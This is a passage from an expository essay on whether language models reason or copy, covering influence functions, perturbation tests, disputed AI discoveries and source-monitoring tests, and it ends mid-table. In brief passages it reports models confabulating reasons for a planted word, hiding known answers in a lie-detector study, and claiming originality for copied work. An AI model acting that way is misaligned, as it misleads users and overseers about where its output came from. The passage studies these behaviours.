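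Shared arbitrary choices are better evidence of copying than shared steps that the task requires. For example, any method for measuring how much a model's answers disagree has to compare the answers, so it means little that two methods both do this. Jung similarly thought that repeated unimportant details were typical of unconscious plagiarism. If each of four choices had ten equally good options, two independent researchers would make all the same choices only once in 10,000 cases. But researchers in a field have common habits, so the real chance is higher. Even when coincidence is unlikely, both documents may have drawn on a third source, such as a textbook.

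### Can anyone refute a claim of reasoning?

Mossel (2026), in *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism*, argues that claims of language models reasoning their way to new science are not yet scientific, because they don't meet the philosopher Karl Popper's requirement that a scientific claim be open to refutation. Most companies keep their training data secret, so nobody can check whether a supposedly new result was already in it, perhaps in another language or notation. They also keep updating their models, which can make an experiment impossible to repeat. And researchers often don't publish their conversations with the model, so readers can't tell how much of the idea came from the researchers.

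Mossel therefore wants the training code, a searchable copy of the training data, the model, and the full transcript to be public for every claimed discovery. Until then, he thinks, treating models as reasoners encourages "automated plagiarism", in which people unknowingly publish uncredited work. He says this can happen without anyone lying, when a model reports that it searched for a result and could not find it, and the user takes this as a sign that the result is new.

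These are good reasons to publish more, especially transcripts. But Mossel's argument combines two claims, that a result is new and that a model reached it by reasoning. Anyone can refute the claim of novelty by finding an earlier publication, without seeing the training data, and this has happened several times with mathematical results.

The claim about reasoning is harder to test, and open training data would not settle it. Mossel says that an output is evidence of plagiarism if someone can point to a near-duplicate in the training data, and evidence of reasoning if no one can. But a near-duplicate doesn't prove plagiarism, because a model can count to 1000 by following a rule even if the sequence was in its training data. The absence of a near-duplicate doesn't prove reasoning either, because the crucial idea may have come from the user. Researchers could remove the near-duplicate and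 retrain the model, as Liu and colleagues did with exact passages, but they would first have to find every paraphrase of the idea.

One of Mossel's examples has a similar weakness. In 2022, DeepMind's system AlphaTensor produced new methods for multiplying matrices, and other researchers later showed that standard computer search could find some of them. Their result makes the discovery less impressive but doesn't show that AlphaTensor copied anything.

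Researchers can also test reasoning without the training data. Mossel suggests comparing how models perform on old and newly derived knowledge, a kind of matched comparison. Another option is to alter a familiar problem and see whether the model can still solve it.

### Changing the problem

Even a small change in a question's wording may make a model fail if it has tied its answer to the original wording, while its performance should decline more gradually if it has learned a general method. *Learned or Memorized?*, presented at a conference in April 2026, reports a test of this idea on eight code-writing models and 19 collections of programming tasks.

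When the task was in English, software produced five paraphrases, ordered by how far they departed from the original. When the task included code, the researchers replaced more and more of the variable names with random ones. Each model answered every version three times, and the researchers averaged the results:

sensitivity = largest drop in average performance from one version to the next

Suppose a model scores 0.80, 0.78, 0.76, 0.36, 0.35 and 0.33 on the six versions. The largest drop is from 0.76 to 0.36, so its sensitivity is 0.40. A model that declines from 0.80 to 0.33 in nearly equal steps loses just as much overall, but its sensitivity is only about 0.10.

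StarCoder had a sensitivity of about 0.8 on the APPS collection, far higher than the other models'. The method should find this, because StarCoder's training data included APPS. But the data also included the CodeContest collection, where StarCoder's sensitivity was much lower.

A high sensitivity score doesn't always mean memorization. A model with a weak grasp of a task may solve a conventional version and fail on an unusual one, whether or not it has seen either before. All eight models had fairly high sensitivity, around 0.4 to 0.7, when writing tests for programs, which the researchers attribute at least partly to the difficulty of the task.

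Low scores are ambiguous too. Many researchers suspected that models had trained on Defects4J, a collection of real software bugs, and CVEFixes, a collection of security flaws. Sensitivity was only 0.2 to 0.4 for Defects4J and below 0.1 for CVEFixes. The study interprets these scores as a sign of generalization, but also suggests that training on many copies of a problem may teach a model to tolerate small changes to it.

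Renaming the variables in a faulty program doesn't change how to repair it, so a model that has memorized the repair and can recognize the program under its new names will pass the test without working anything out. A better test would change the problem so that the old answer is wrong, for example by asking for the third-largest number in a list instead of the second-largest. The researchers left such changes to future work.

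Perturbation tests also need a baseline, because rewording can make a question harder even for a model that never saw the original. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, rewrote 100 questions from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam, to refer to key people and things only indirectly. The average accuracy of six models fell from 61.5 to 54.5 percent. The researchers did not try the same rewording on questions that the models could not have seen, so the fall may partly reflect the difficulty of the new versions. DeepSeek-R1 got only 29 percent of the original questions right, close to the 25 percent expected from guessing among four options. That score is implausibly low for this model and suggests a fault in the measurement.

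In another experiment, the researchers hid a long word in each question and asked the models to supply it. The models succeeded 47 percent of the time on average, and the researchers compared this with the 0.002 percent expected from picking words at random. But anyone who knows English can often guess a missing word from the rest of the sentence. A fairer comparison would be the models' success rate on newly written questions.

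### Tracing an answer to training documents

Perturbation tests give no information about which documents a model learned from. Influence functions, mentioned earlier as a substitute for retraining, are meant to provide it by estimating how much each training document affected the probability of an answer:

influence = (gradient for the answer) × (inverse curvature) × (gradient for the document)

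Each gradient measures how the loss on a text changes when the weights change slightly. The influence is positive if training on the document moves the weights in a direction that also makes the answer more probable. The curvature term discounts directions in which the loss rises steeply, since training can't move the weights far in those directions.

In an invented example with two weights, the gradients are 2 and −1 for the answer and 3 and 1 for the document, and the curvatures are 2 and 1. The influence is (2 × 3)/2 + (−1 × 1)/1 = 2, so the document makes the answer more probable. A real model has billions of weights, so researchers have to approximate the curvature, for example with the K-FAC method that Merullo and colleagues used to rank weights.

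Ruis, Mozes and colleagues applied influence functions to two models from Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion parameters (*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, 2024). They gave each model 40 factual questions, such as the height of the tallest mountain, and 40 simple mathematical ones, such as (7 − 4) × 7. For every answer, they ranked the same 5 million pieces of training text by influence.

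The 500 most influential texts contained the answers to 55 percent of the factual questions for the smaller model and 30 percent for the larger one. They almost never contained the answers to the mathematical questions, even when those answers occurred elsewhere in the 5 million texts. Instead, they often demonstrated a method, such as a formula or computer code for calculating the slope of a line. A text that helped with one slope question also tended to help with others with different numbers. Individual texts usually had less influence on the mathematical answers than on the factual ones.

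Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models had learned general procedures from many documents rather than retrieving solutions. The evidence fits this well for the tasks they studied, but these were routine exercises the models could solve reliably. A model's answer to a hard proof might depend much more on one paper. The 5 million texts were also a sample of the training data, so the most influential document for some answers may not have been among them.

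An experiment that changed the training data supports their conclusion. *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) reports that training a model first on certain kinds of procedural data made it better at particular tasks later. For multiplication, this worked better than training first on ordinary web text. Other combinations of data and task brought no benefit.

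It is less certain whether influence functions find the right documents. When Ruis and colleagues removed highly ranked texts from the data for a later stage of training, accuracy fell more than when they removed random texts. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) ran a stricter test on small models. They removed every sentence they could find that mentioned both names in a fact, such as Warsaw and Poland, then trained one model on the remaining data and another on all of it. For the facts that only the second model knew, they checked whether influence functions ranked the removed sentences highly.

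For facts such as "Warsaw is the capital of Poland", at most 35 percent of the ten highest-ranked sentences mentioned both names. In the model trained on Wikipedia, about two thirds mentioned only one, which is not enough to learn the fact. The method worked better for some grammatical patterns, such as the one in "There are few cars", which appeared in up to 86 percent of the top ten sentences.

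Removing the sentences also lowered the Wikipedia model's accuracy surprisingly little, from 20.5 to 17.3 percent on facts that its training data supported. The model may have given some answers because they were common, or the search may have missed sentences that stated the facts differently.

Results from other evaluations conflict. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) notes that simple keyword search finds relevant documents better than gradient-based methods on some tests and worse on others. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates corresponded only weakly to the effect of changing the data. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) reports better results for a different method, which adjusts one copy of a model to make an output more likely and another copy to make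 it less likely, then looks for training texts whose loss differs most between the two copies. The method's rankings agreed closely with the results of retraining.

A high rank is therefore a reason to read a document, but it doesn't prove that the model took an idea from it, because an article on the same topic can rank highly without containing the idea.

### Old solutions to open problems

Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester keeps a public list of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. In October 2025, OpenAI researcher Sébastien Bubeck posted that GPT-5 had "solved" problem 339 by finding that someone had solved it 20 years earlier, according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*. A colleague then announced similar finds for ten problems listed as open. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, described these finds as GPT-5 solving ten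 previously unsolved problems.

According to Slashdot's *OpenAI Claims It Solved an 80-Year-Old Math Problem*, Bloom called Weil's post "a dramatic misrepresentation". The Decoder explained that "open" on Bloom's site means only that Bloom does not know of a solution. Weil deleted the post.

Olson (2025), in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, wrote that GPT-5 had taken answers from the internet and passed them off as its own. That seems unfair. The mathematician Mehtaab Sawhney, who made one of the first finds, told Scientific American that ChatGPT's answer simply said there was a reference. The answer had credited the source, and a person made the false claim of novelty.

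A case from that December is closer to plagiarism. Kevin Barreto, a student, posted a proof of problem 333 that he and a friend had got from GPT-5.2, believing it to be the first Erdős problem solved by AI alone. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, another user pointed out within hours that Erdős had settled the problem in a 1977 paper. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that problem 397 was also already solved, as a question from a 2012 Chinese olympiad selection test. These discoveries refuted the claims of novelty, but they don't show whether the models had learned the proofs from the earlier sources or worked them out independently. Comparing the arbitrary choices in each pair of proofs might help to tell.

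In January 2026, Barreto and his friend obtained a proof of problem 728. A forum member who had often found earlier solutions to such problems searched for one to this problem and found none, according to *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026). A failed search by an expert is good evidence of novelty but can't prove it.

In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) used Google's Gemini to examine 700 problems listed as open, and warned of "subconscious plagiarism" by AI. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) gives their results as five apparently new solutions and eight already in the literature. Quanta Magazine later put the figures at four and nine, which suggests someone had found an earlier solution to one of the five problems.

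In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom try to avoid this difficulty by testing models on 68 Erdős problems that were still open in August 2026. GPT-6 Astra solved two of them (3 percent) with a budget of $300 per problem. Unless Bloom overlooked an old paper containing a solution, the model could not have copied those solutions whole. Its low score doesn't suggest that it relies on copying elsewhere, because Bloom chose the problems partly because they were hard.

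### New results from known parts

In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved Erdős's 1946 conjecture about the maximum number of pairs among n points in a plane that can be exactly one unit apart. The model constructed arrangements that exceed the conjectured limit, and nine mathematicians verified the proof (*Automation Without Understanding*, 2026). Mathematicians had generally believed the conjecture, and nobody had published a disproof for the model to copy.

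The proof uses class field towers, which mathematicians had developed for other purposes in algebraic number theory. The model must have learned about these from existing work and may even have memorized some statements about them word for word, but no one had successfully applied such ideas to this problem before. Human mathematicians also build proofs from known theorems, and they commit plagiarism only if they present someone else's distinctive contribution as their own.

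Another long-standing conjecture, the Jacobian conjecture, was disproved in July. It concerns polynomial maps, which take a list of numbers to another list using only addition and multiplication. The Jacobian determinant of such a map measures how much it stretches or shrinks space near each point. Terence Tao's *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) states the conjecture that if this determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map can reverse the first one. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a three-dimensional map that has such a determinant but no polynomial inverse.

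In *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) confirmed the counterexample with a proof checker. They note that Alpöge, in the announcement, credited the mathematician Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and the model Claude Fable with work that led to the counterexample. The counterexample was new, so Fable could not have copied it from a published paper. But novelty alone doesn't show how much of the work Fable did or which earlier ideas it used. Finding that out would require the transcript, as Mossel argues, and a search for the individual steps in earlier papers.

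### A disputed discovery in biology

In September 2026, Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists use to edit genes. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who had done doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, said it was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that his team there had shared with Claude. Hunt (2026) reports in *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* that Rodríguez Mestre did not accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than the company suggested.

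The Irish Times (2026), in *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, reported Anthropic's reply that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team had no access to them. If that is right, the Copenhagen team's conversations could not have reached the agents through training or through the biologists.

The similarity of the two findings is weak evidence of copying, because the DNA pattern exists in nature and two groups looking for such patterns can find the same one. The timing and the shared conversations are reasons to investigate, but they don't show that anyone used the Copenhagen work.

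The instructions and logs of the 950 agents would show how much people had guided them. Anthropic could also repeat the search with a model whose training ended before the Copenhagen team first discussed its work with Claude. If that model found the same system from the same instructions, the discovery would not have required training on the team's conversations. The instructions could still contain a hint, so someone outside the company would need to read them.

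## Can a language model tell where its output came from?

Asking Claude whether its agents had used the Copenhagen work would be much easier than auditing their logs, but the answer would be of little use unless models can tell where their output came from. This involves two separate abilities: distinguishing the model's own words in a conversation from the user's, and identifying which parts of its output came from a particular training text. The first should be easier, because a model normally receives the whole conversation as input each time it answers but can't look up its training texts.

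### Who supplied the word?

In psychology, reality monitoring is the ability to tell what one perceived from what one imagined. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard, 2026) adapted a test of this ability from research on people. In some trials, a model received two related words and had to repeat the second. In others, it received only the first and had to generate the second. The model then classified the second word as coming from outside or from itself, and rated its confidence from 1 to 6.

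The team tested six open models from the Gemma 3 and Llama families, none of them a frontier system. When asked immediately, every model correctly identified all of its own words. This result is less impressive because some models also labeled supplied words as their own. In one version of the test, the smallest model, Gemma 3 12B, recognized only 47.9 percent of the supplied words as supplied. In another version, it failed to repeat 63.2 percent of the supplied words. If a model replaces the supplied word with one of its own, "from myself" is arguably the right answer.

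In a second experiment, the models completed 10 or 20 pairs before answering any questions about them. In half the sessions, they received feedback after each answer. The table shows how often they identified the source correctly.

| Delayed test | Own words | Supplied words | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Without feedback | 38.5% | 76.3% | 57.4% |
| With feedback | 56.7% | 56.5% | 56.6% |
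| All sessions | 47.6% | 66.4% | 57.0% |

Guessing would give an average score of 50 percent. Without feedback, the models answered "supplied" about 69 percent of the time, which raised their score on supplied words and lowered it on their own words. One version of Gemma 3 27B got all of its own words wrong in 376 of 400 sessions. Feedback removed the preference for "supplied" but did not improve the average score.

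The averages hide large differences between models. To separate a model's ability to tell the sources apart from its preference for one answer, Ranjan and colleagues used a measure from signal detection theory:

d′ = z(share of own words called own) − z(share of supplied words called own)

The function z converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. A model that labels 84 percent of its own words and 16 percent of the supplied words as its own has a d′ of about 1 − (−1) = 2. A model that labels the same share of both as its own has a d′ of 0, no matter which answer it gives more often.

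Without feedback, most models had a d′ near 0. Llama 3.3 70B was the exception, with 2.01 in the shorter sessions, and feedback raised this to 2.28. Gemma 3 12B fell to −0.95 with feedback, so it was wrong more often than chance. This suggests it had some information about the source but applied it backwards, though the feedback on earlier answers could also have caused the errors.

The models' confidence did not indicate their accuracy in the delayed test. On average, it was only 0.001 points higher when they were right than when they were wrong. Without feedback, they were 0.06 points more confident when right, and with feedback, they were 0.06 points more confident when wrong. Even Llama 3.3, which became more accurate with feedback, tended to be more confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones, because its confidence differed between its own words and the supplied ones.

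People doing similar tasks also tend to say that they were given words they had imagined. Ranjan and colleagues argue that the models' results fit the source-monitoring framework, because perceived words should leave more detail to judge by. But a preference for answering "supplied" would produce the same pattern in the averages. The "delay" was more conversation rather than elapsed time. The team used the software's default limit on how much text the models could receive. If some sessions exceeded that limit, the software may have cut off the earliest pairs, leaving the models to guess.

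### Recognizing its own writing

Newer models can sometimes detect text that someone has inserted into their side of a conversation. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) found that Claude Opus 4.5 distinguished inserted text from its own with 55 to 68 percent accuracy (chance is 50 percent) and never disowned text it had written.

The task is harder without the conversation. *Know Thyself?* (2025) asked ten models whether they had written a given text. Most scored below the 90 percent they would have gotten by always answering no. When asked which of the ten had written it, they did about as well as random guessing.

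Models can still react differently to their own writing without reporting that they recognize it. Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, measured this with entropy, which is low when a model puts most of its probability on a few possible next tokens. They had five models answer the same 20 prompts, then process all the answers. Every model had lower entropy on its own answers than on any other model's. The effect was nearly absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and largest in those with about 70 billion. A version of Llama not yet trained to act as an assistant did not show it.

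Part of the explanation is that a model's own text contains few tokens to which the model would have assigned a low probability. But memorized text is also highly predictable to the model, so predictability alone can't show whether the model composed a passage or is reciting it. Asvin G. and Lindsey also found that, when asked directly, models could often tell whether someone had inserted text, but they relied on a different internal mechanism, so their answers don't simply reflect their implicit recognition.

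### From the prompt or from training?

Researchers can also look for signs of the source in the model's activations instead of relying on its answer. They usually do this with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict some property from them.

*Probing Language Models on Their Knowledge Source* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2024) used prompts that contradicted what a model had learned. A prompt might state that Elvis Presley was a citizen of Japan and then ask for his citizenship. The answer "Japan" came from the prompt, and "the USA" came from training. The best probe predicted the source with 87 percent accuracy. A control probe, which used the activations for the first word of the prompt, did no better than chance, as expected, because the contradiction came later. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) used the same kind of prompt to study neurons that may help settle such conflicts.

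These prompts always contain a conflict, so the probe may be detecting how the model resolved it rather than where the answer came from. Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, avoided this by making only one source available at a time:

1. Take a passage from Wikipedia and choose a name in it.
2. Ask the model for the name without showing it the passage.
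3. If the model knows the name, delete it from the passage, so that a correct answer has to come from training.
4. If the model doesn't know the name, leave it in the passage, so that a correct answer has to come from the prompt.
5. Have the model complete a sentence that requires the name, and train the probe on its activations.

The probes scored up to 0.96 (1 is perfect) on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Classifiers that saw only the text of the passages scored 0.65 to 0.68, so differences in wording explain some but not most of the result. The new probes also did better than the older ones on the kind of prompt used in the earlier work, scoring 0.77 to 0.81 compared with 0.64 to 0.76.

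The text-only comparison matters because a probe that performs well may be using information that anyone could read in the output. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) found that ten simple features of a model's visible answer predicted whether it was correct at least as well as the probes did.

Brink and colleagues also considered whether their probe was only detecting that the model knew a fact. When the model knew the answer and the passage also contained it, the probe attributed 87.1 percent of answers to the passage, so it was not just detecting knowledge. But when the correct answer appeared in an unrelated passage, accuracy fell to 72 percent for the simpler probe and 54 percent for a more complex one.

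Even a perfect probe of this kind would not separate memorization from generalization, because "training" includes a sentence memorized from one web page, a fact repeated on thousands of pages, and an answer worked out with a learned rule. The probe would help with cases like the *Star Trek* monologue, where the question is whether ChatGPT copied from the prompt, but it couldn't identify which training text, if any, a model used.

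### Recognizing a training text

*DE-COP* (2024) tests recognition with a multiple-choice quiz. The model sees a passage from a book along with three paraphrases, in all 24 possible orders, and has to pick the original. A model may pick correctly without having seen the book, because human prose can differ noticeably from a machine's paraphrase. The test therefore uses books published after the model's training as a baseline.

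*Beyond Public Access in LLM Pre-Training Data* (Rosenblat, O'Reilly and Strauss, 2025) gave this quiz to three OpenAI models, using books from the technical publisher O'Reilly Media. On paywalled text, GPT-4o scored 0.82, meaning that a randomly chosen book from before the training cutoff had an 82 percent chance of being recognized at a higher rate than a randomly chosen later book. GPT-4o mini scored 0.56 and GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.54, both close to chance (0.5).

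GPT-4o mini has the same cutoff date as GPT-4o but scored low, so changes in language over time are less likely to explain the result. But the GPT-4o figure comes from only 24 books and has a wide confidence interval, from 0.60 to 0.96. The team also found that two of the supposedly unseen books were contaminated.

Another approach is to hide a word that is hard to guess from the rest of the passage, such as "loam" in a sentence about soft ground, and ask the model to fill it in. According to *Information-Guided Identification of Training Data Imprint in (Proprietary) Large Language Models* (2025), this identifies memorized book passages more precisely than asking for a continuation.

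Both tests measure memory for the item rather than source memory. A model can pick the original wording because it assigns that wording a higher probability than the paraphrases, without any information about which book the wording came from or whether its training data included any books.

### Training a model to cite its sources

Developers could instead store the source along with the text. Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024), in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, note that standard training neglects attribution. They created 100,000 documents containing facts about invented people and gave each document an identifier made from parts of the people's surnames, such as "bro-goo-aus-joh". After training a 1.1-billion-parameter model on all of the documents, they used half of them to teach it to answer questions with citations and tested it on the other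 half.

Placing the identifier once at the beginning or end of a document worked poorly, apparently because the model linked it to the whole document rather than to individual facts. Repeating it after every sentence worked much better. The model then answered 88.8 percent of the questions correctly. Its first choice of citation was the right document for only 47.3 percent of those answers, though that is far above chance with so many documents.

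Repeating the identifiers made the training text about 80 percent longer and the model worse at predicting ordinary text. A method with less overhead kept the identifier at the end but taught the model to recite the rest of the document before citing it. The training data also had to include several versions of each document with the sentences in different orders. *Cite Pretrain* (2025) later used document titles as identifiers because models memorized titles better than numbers.

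In the experiment by Khalifa and colleagues, each fact appeared in only one document, apart from the reordered versions, so the document that supported an answer was also the one the model had learned the fact from. On the web, thousands of pages may state the same fact, so a model could cite a page that supports its answer even though it learned the fact elsewhere or worked it out. Such a citation helps a reader check the answer, but it doesn't show what the model copied.

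### Where the comparison with people fails

In Brown and Murphy's experiment, students who plagiarized a word from the group session had heard it from a particular person in a particular room, and could later recover or misjudge those details. Ordinary pretraining, a model's main stage of training, does not record the circumstances in which the model encountered a text, and the source leaves a trace only if it affects the text, for example through a byline, a web address or a recognizable style. A model may therefore have no source information to misjudge for much of what it has learned. If it wrongly labels an idea from such material as new, it has not confused two sources in the way a person does, so "unconscious plagiarism" is a misleading name for the error.

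Chauvet (2024), in *Memory Traces*, gave a model with 7 billion parameters a classic memory test and concluded that such models preserve little information about where a memory came from. The model had to memorize words in a chat and then recall each one from two cues, an associated word and a rhyme. It succeeded with both cues for 1 to 2 percent of the words, compared with 27 to 33 percent for people in the original experiment. This is weak evidence about source memory because Chauvet never asked the model where a word had come from. The model was also so bad at rhymes that Chauvet had to take the rhyming cues from a pronouncing dictionary.

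A second difference is that people who plagiarize unconsciously believe the idea is their own, while a model's claim of originality may not express a belief at all. A chatbot may write "I came up with this" because people often write such sentences, or because its developers trained it to speak as an assistant who has ideas.

A model's answer can also differ from what its activations show. Dingeto (2026), in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, adapted a forensic test in which a suspect sees a true detail of the crime among plausible false ones. Dingeto gave eight models questions with candidate answers and used their activations to identify which answer they recognized as correct. On questions the models could answer, the method was 70 to 87 percent accurate, compared with 25 percent by chance. Recognition stayed high when a model hid an answer it knew, but fell to the level for unknown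 facts when researchers removed the knowledge from the model. A model's denial therefore doesn't prove that it lacks the knowledge, though the test doesn't show where that knowledge came from.

Models also reproduce far longer passages than people do. Participants in the experiments on unconscious plagiarism mostly repeated single words or short ideas, while Llama 3.1 70B produced almost all of a 304-page novel. Two people can easily name the same bird by coincidence, but coincidence can rarely explain a long matching passage. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* reports a test on four books published after all of the tested models had finished training. The researchers extracted no text unique to those books from any model. Human experiments therefore add little when a model recites a chapter, but are more relevant when it repeats a short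 phrase or restates someone's idea in new words.

### The case for keeping the comparison

A more limited comparison is still possible despite these differences. According to the source-monitoring framework, people have no stored labels of origin either and infer origins from other cues. A model that can identify origins at all may do the same. The comparison is worth keeping if such cues exist inside models and if changing them changes which text the models identify as their own. There is some evidence for both.

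Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (*Fresh in memory*, 2025) found that a model's activations can contain information about when it learned something. They trained Llama 3.2 1B on six similar sets of facts, one after another. The facts concerned famous people under made-up names such as "sjdhf", so the model could not use what it had learned about them before. Afterwards, probes could distinguish names in the first set from names in the last with about 90 percent accuracy, including names not used to train the probes. After some further training, the model could also identify which stage a name came from with about 80 percent accuracy, for names not included in that further training.

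The signal remained after the team controlled for the model's loss and confidence, so it did not simply reflect how well the model had learned each set. When they trained the model on one of the earlier sets again, that set moved to the "most recent" position. After 30 more passes through all six sets mixed together, the probes still distinguished the first set from the last with about 63 percent accuracy (chance is 50 percent).

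So the objection that training leaves no record of the occasion is too strong, at least for training in separate stages. But knowing roughly when a model learned a name is much less informative than knowing which document the name came from. Pretraining also typically mixes texts from many sources, and the probes could not tell the six sets apart when they were mixed from the beginning.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) provides evidence that changing an internal cue can change whether a model claims a word as its own. Claude Opus 4.1 read a sentence and had to say the first word that came to mind, but the researchers replaced its answer with a random word, such as "bread". When they asked whether it had meant to say that, the model usually called it an accident. They then repeated the test, but added the pattern of activations for "bread" to the model's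 own while it read the sentence. This time, the model often said it had meant the word and invented a reason for having thought of it.

This depended on the content and timing of the planted pattern. Planting the pattern for an unrelated word was less effective, and planting the right pattern only after the word had appeared did not have a similar effect. The model apparently checked the word against a trace of what it had been about to output, and the researchers had planted a false trace. Perfect and Stark's participants made a comparable mistake when they claimed to have come up with ideas they had only improved.

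The experiment has limits. Ordinary use doesn't involve planting activations in this way, the results probably depend on the wording of the prompt, and the word came from the conversation rather than from a training text. Nobody has yet shown that a passage memorized in training can leave a similar false sign that the model wrote it. Such a sign would be the closest equivalent of unconscious plagiarism in a language model, and researchers could look for it without assuming that the model believes anything.

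## What would a source-memory test of a language model measure?

Suppose a woman says that a colleague suggested buying a second printer. She may remember both the suggestion and who made it, remember only the suggestion and guess that it was his, or remember neither and guess both. Her answer is the same in every case, so psychologists use statistical models to estimate how often people remember and how often they guess. Researchers could analyse a language model's answers in the same way.

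### Hits, false alarms and caution

In a recognition test, participants study a list of items, then see them again mixed with new ones and call each item old or new. The hit rate, H, is the share of old items they call old, and the false-alarm rate, F, is the share of new items they call old. A person who calls everything old has a perfect hit rate, so the hit rate means little on its own.

Signal detection theory assumes that every item feels familiar to some degree. *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (2026) gives the standard version. Familiarity follows a normal curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on d′/2 for old items and on −d′/2 for new ones. A person answers "old" whenever an item's familiarity exceeds a criterion, c, which is higher for more cautious people. The two rates are then:

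H = Φ(d′/2 − c) and F = Φ(−d′/2 − c)

The function Φ is the reverse of z, so it converts a number of standard deviations into a share. If we apply z to both rates and subtract, the criterion cancels out:

z(H) − z(F) = (d′/2 − c) − (−d′/2 − c) = d′

Ranjan and colleagues calculated d′ for models' judgements about their own and supplied words. In the immediate test, every model had a perfect hit rate, which the team adjusted to about 99.7 percent because z(1) is infinite. The models' d′ values therefore differed only because their false-alarm rates did.

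The criterion cancels out only if familiarity follows two normal curves of equal width. In *Measuring memory is harder than you think*, Brady, Robinson and colleagues (2022) illustrate the problem with two imaginary people who each study 1,000 objects and then see them again with 1,000 new ones.

| | Hits | False alarms | H − F | d′ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| John | 80% | 15% | 65 points | 1.88 |
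| Tim | 90% | 50% | 40 points | 1.28 |
| Tim, if he were more cautious | 85% | 10% | 75 points | 2.32 |

Tim has a better memory than John, although John scores better on both measures in the first two rows. Tim calls an object old at the slightest hint of familiarity. If he were more cautious, he would have more hits than John and fewer false alarms. Researchers can't tell this from one pair of rates. Brady and colleagues recommend showing an old and a new item together and asking which one the person saw, which largely removes the effect of caution. Researchers can also collect confidence ratings and plot hits against false alarms at each level of confidence, which gives an ROC curve. Tim's curve is above John's everywhere.

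### Adding the source

A source test also asks where each item came from. Participants might hear some words from speaker A and others from speaker B, then answer "A", "B" or "new" for each word on a longer list. Batchelder and Riefer (1990), in *Multinomial Processing Models of Source Monitoring*, introduced a family of models that separate recognizing an item from knowing its source. Bayen, Murnane and Erdfelder published a widely used version in 1996, which Wulff (2020), in *The Nature of Knowledge Reliance in Source Guessing*, describes as a tree of possible mental steps. For a word from speaker A, the steps are:

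1. The participant recognizes the word with probability D.
2. If she recognizes it, she remembers the speaker with probability d and answers "A". Otherwise she guesses the speaker, choosing A with probability a.
3. If she doesn't recognize the word, she guesses that it is old with probability b and then guesses speaker A with probability g. Otherwise she answers "new".

Adding up the routes to each answer gives:

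P("A") = Dd + D(1 − d)a + (1 − D)bg

P("B") = D(1 − d)(1 − a) + (1 − D)b(1 − g)

P("new") = (1 − D)(1 − b)

Suppose D is 0.6, d is 0.5 and b is 0.4, and that she is equally likely to guess either speaker, so a and g are both 0.5.

| What happens | Answers "A" | Answers "B" | Answers "new" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recognizes the word and remembers the speaker | 30% | – | – |
| Recognizes the word and guesses the speaker | 15% | 15% | – |
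| Doesn't recognize the word but guesses "old" | 8% | 8% | – |
| Doesn't recognize the word and guesses "new" | – | – | 24% |
| Total | 53% | 23% | 24% |

More than two fifths of the correct "A" answers are lucky guesses.

Researchers see only the totals and must infer the probabilities from them. In the version by Bayen and colleagues, participants can also recognize that a word is new, perhaps because they are sure they would have remembered it. Suppose they recognize old and new words with the same probability, D, of 0.6. They then guess on the other 40 percent of new words and call 16 percent of all new words old. They also call 24 percent of old words new. These two error rates add up to 1 − D, so researchers can calculate that D is 0.6. Participants answer "A" for 53 percent of A's words and, if the two speakers are equally memorable, for 23 percent of B's. Guessing adds equally to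 both percentages, so the 30-point difference is Dd, where d is the probability of remembering who said a recognized word. Therefore, d is 0.30/0.60 = 0.5.

### Why raw source errors mislead

Someone who never remembers a speaker could give the same answers for A's words. If she recognizes words equally well but guesses "A" about 70 percent of the time, she will also answer "A" for 53 percent of them, "B" for 23 percent and "new" for 24 percent. Her guessing shows only in her answers for B's words, because she answers "A" for 53 percent of those too. Riefer, Hu and Batchelder argued in *Response Strategies in Source Monitoring* (1994) that several such biases can combine and make source experiments hard to interpret.

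Guesses about a source are rarely random. Wulff describes experiments in which a young person and an old person each make equal numbers of statements that people expect from the young and from the old, such as "I rarely get sick" and "I go to church every Sunday". When participants can't remember who said something, they tend to choose the speaker who fits the stereotype. If most items of one kind do come from one source, people often notice and guess accordingly. A language model has learned a lot about who typically writes what, so it could identify many sources correctly without any memory of them.

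The form of the question also changes the error rate. The table uses the probabilities from the example to compare four ways of testing the same person on A's words.

| Question | Counted as an error | Error rate |
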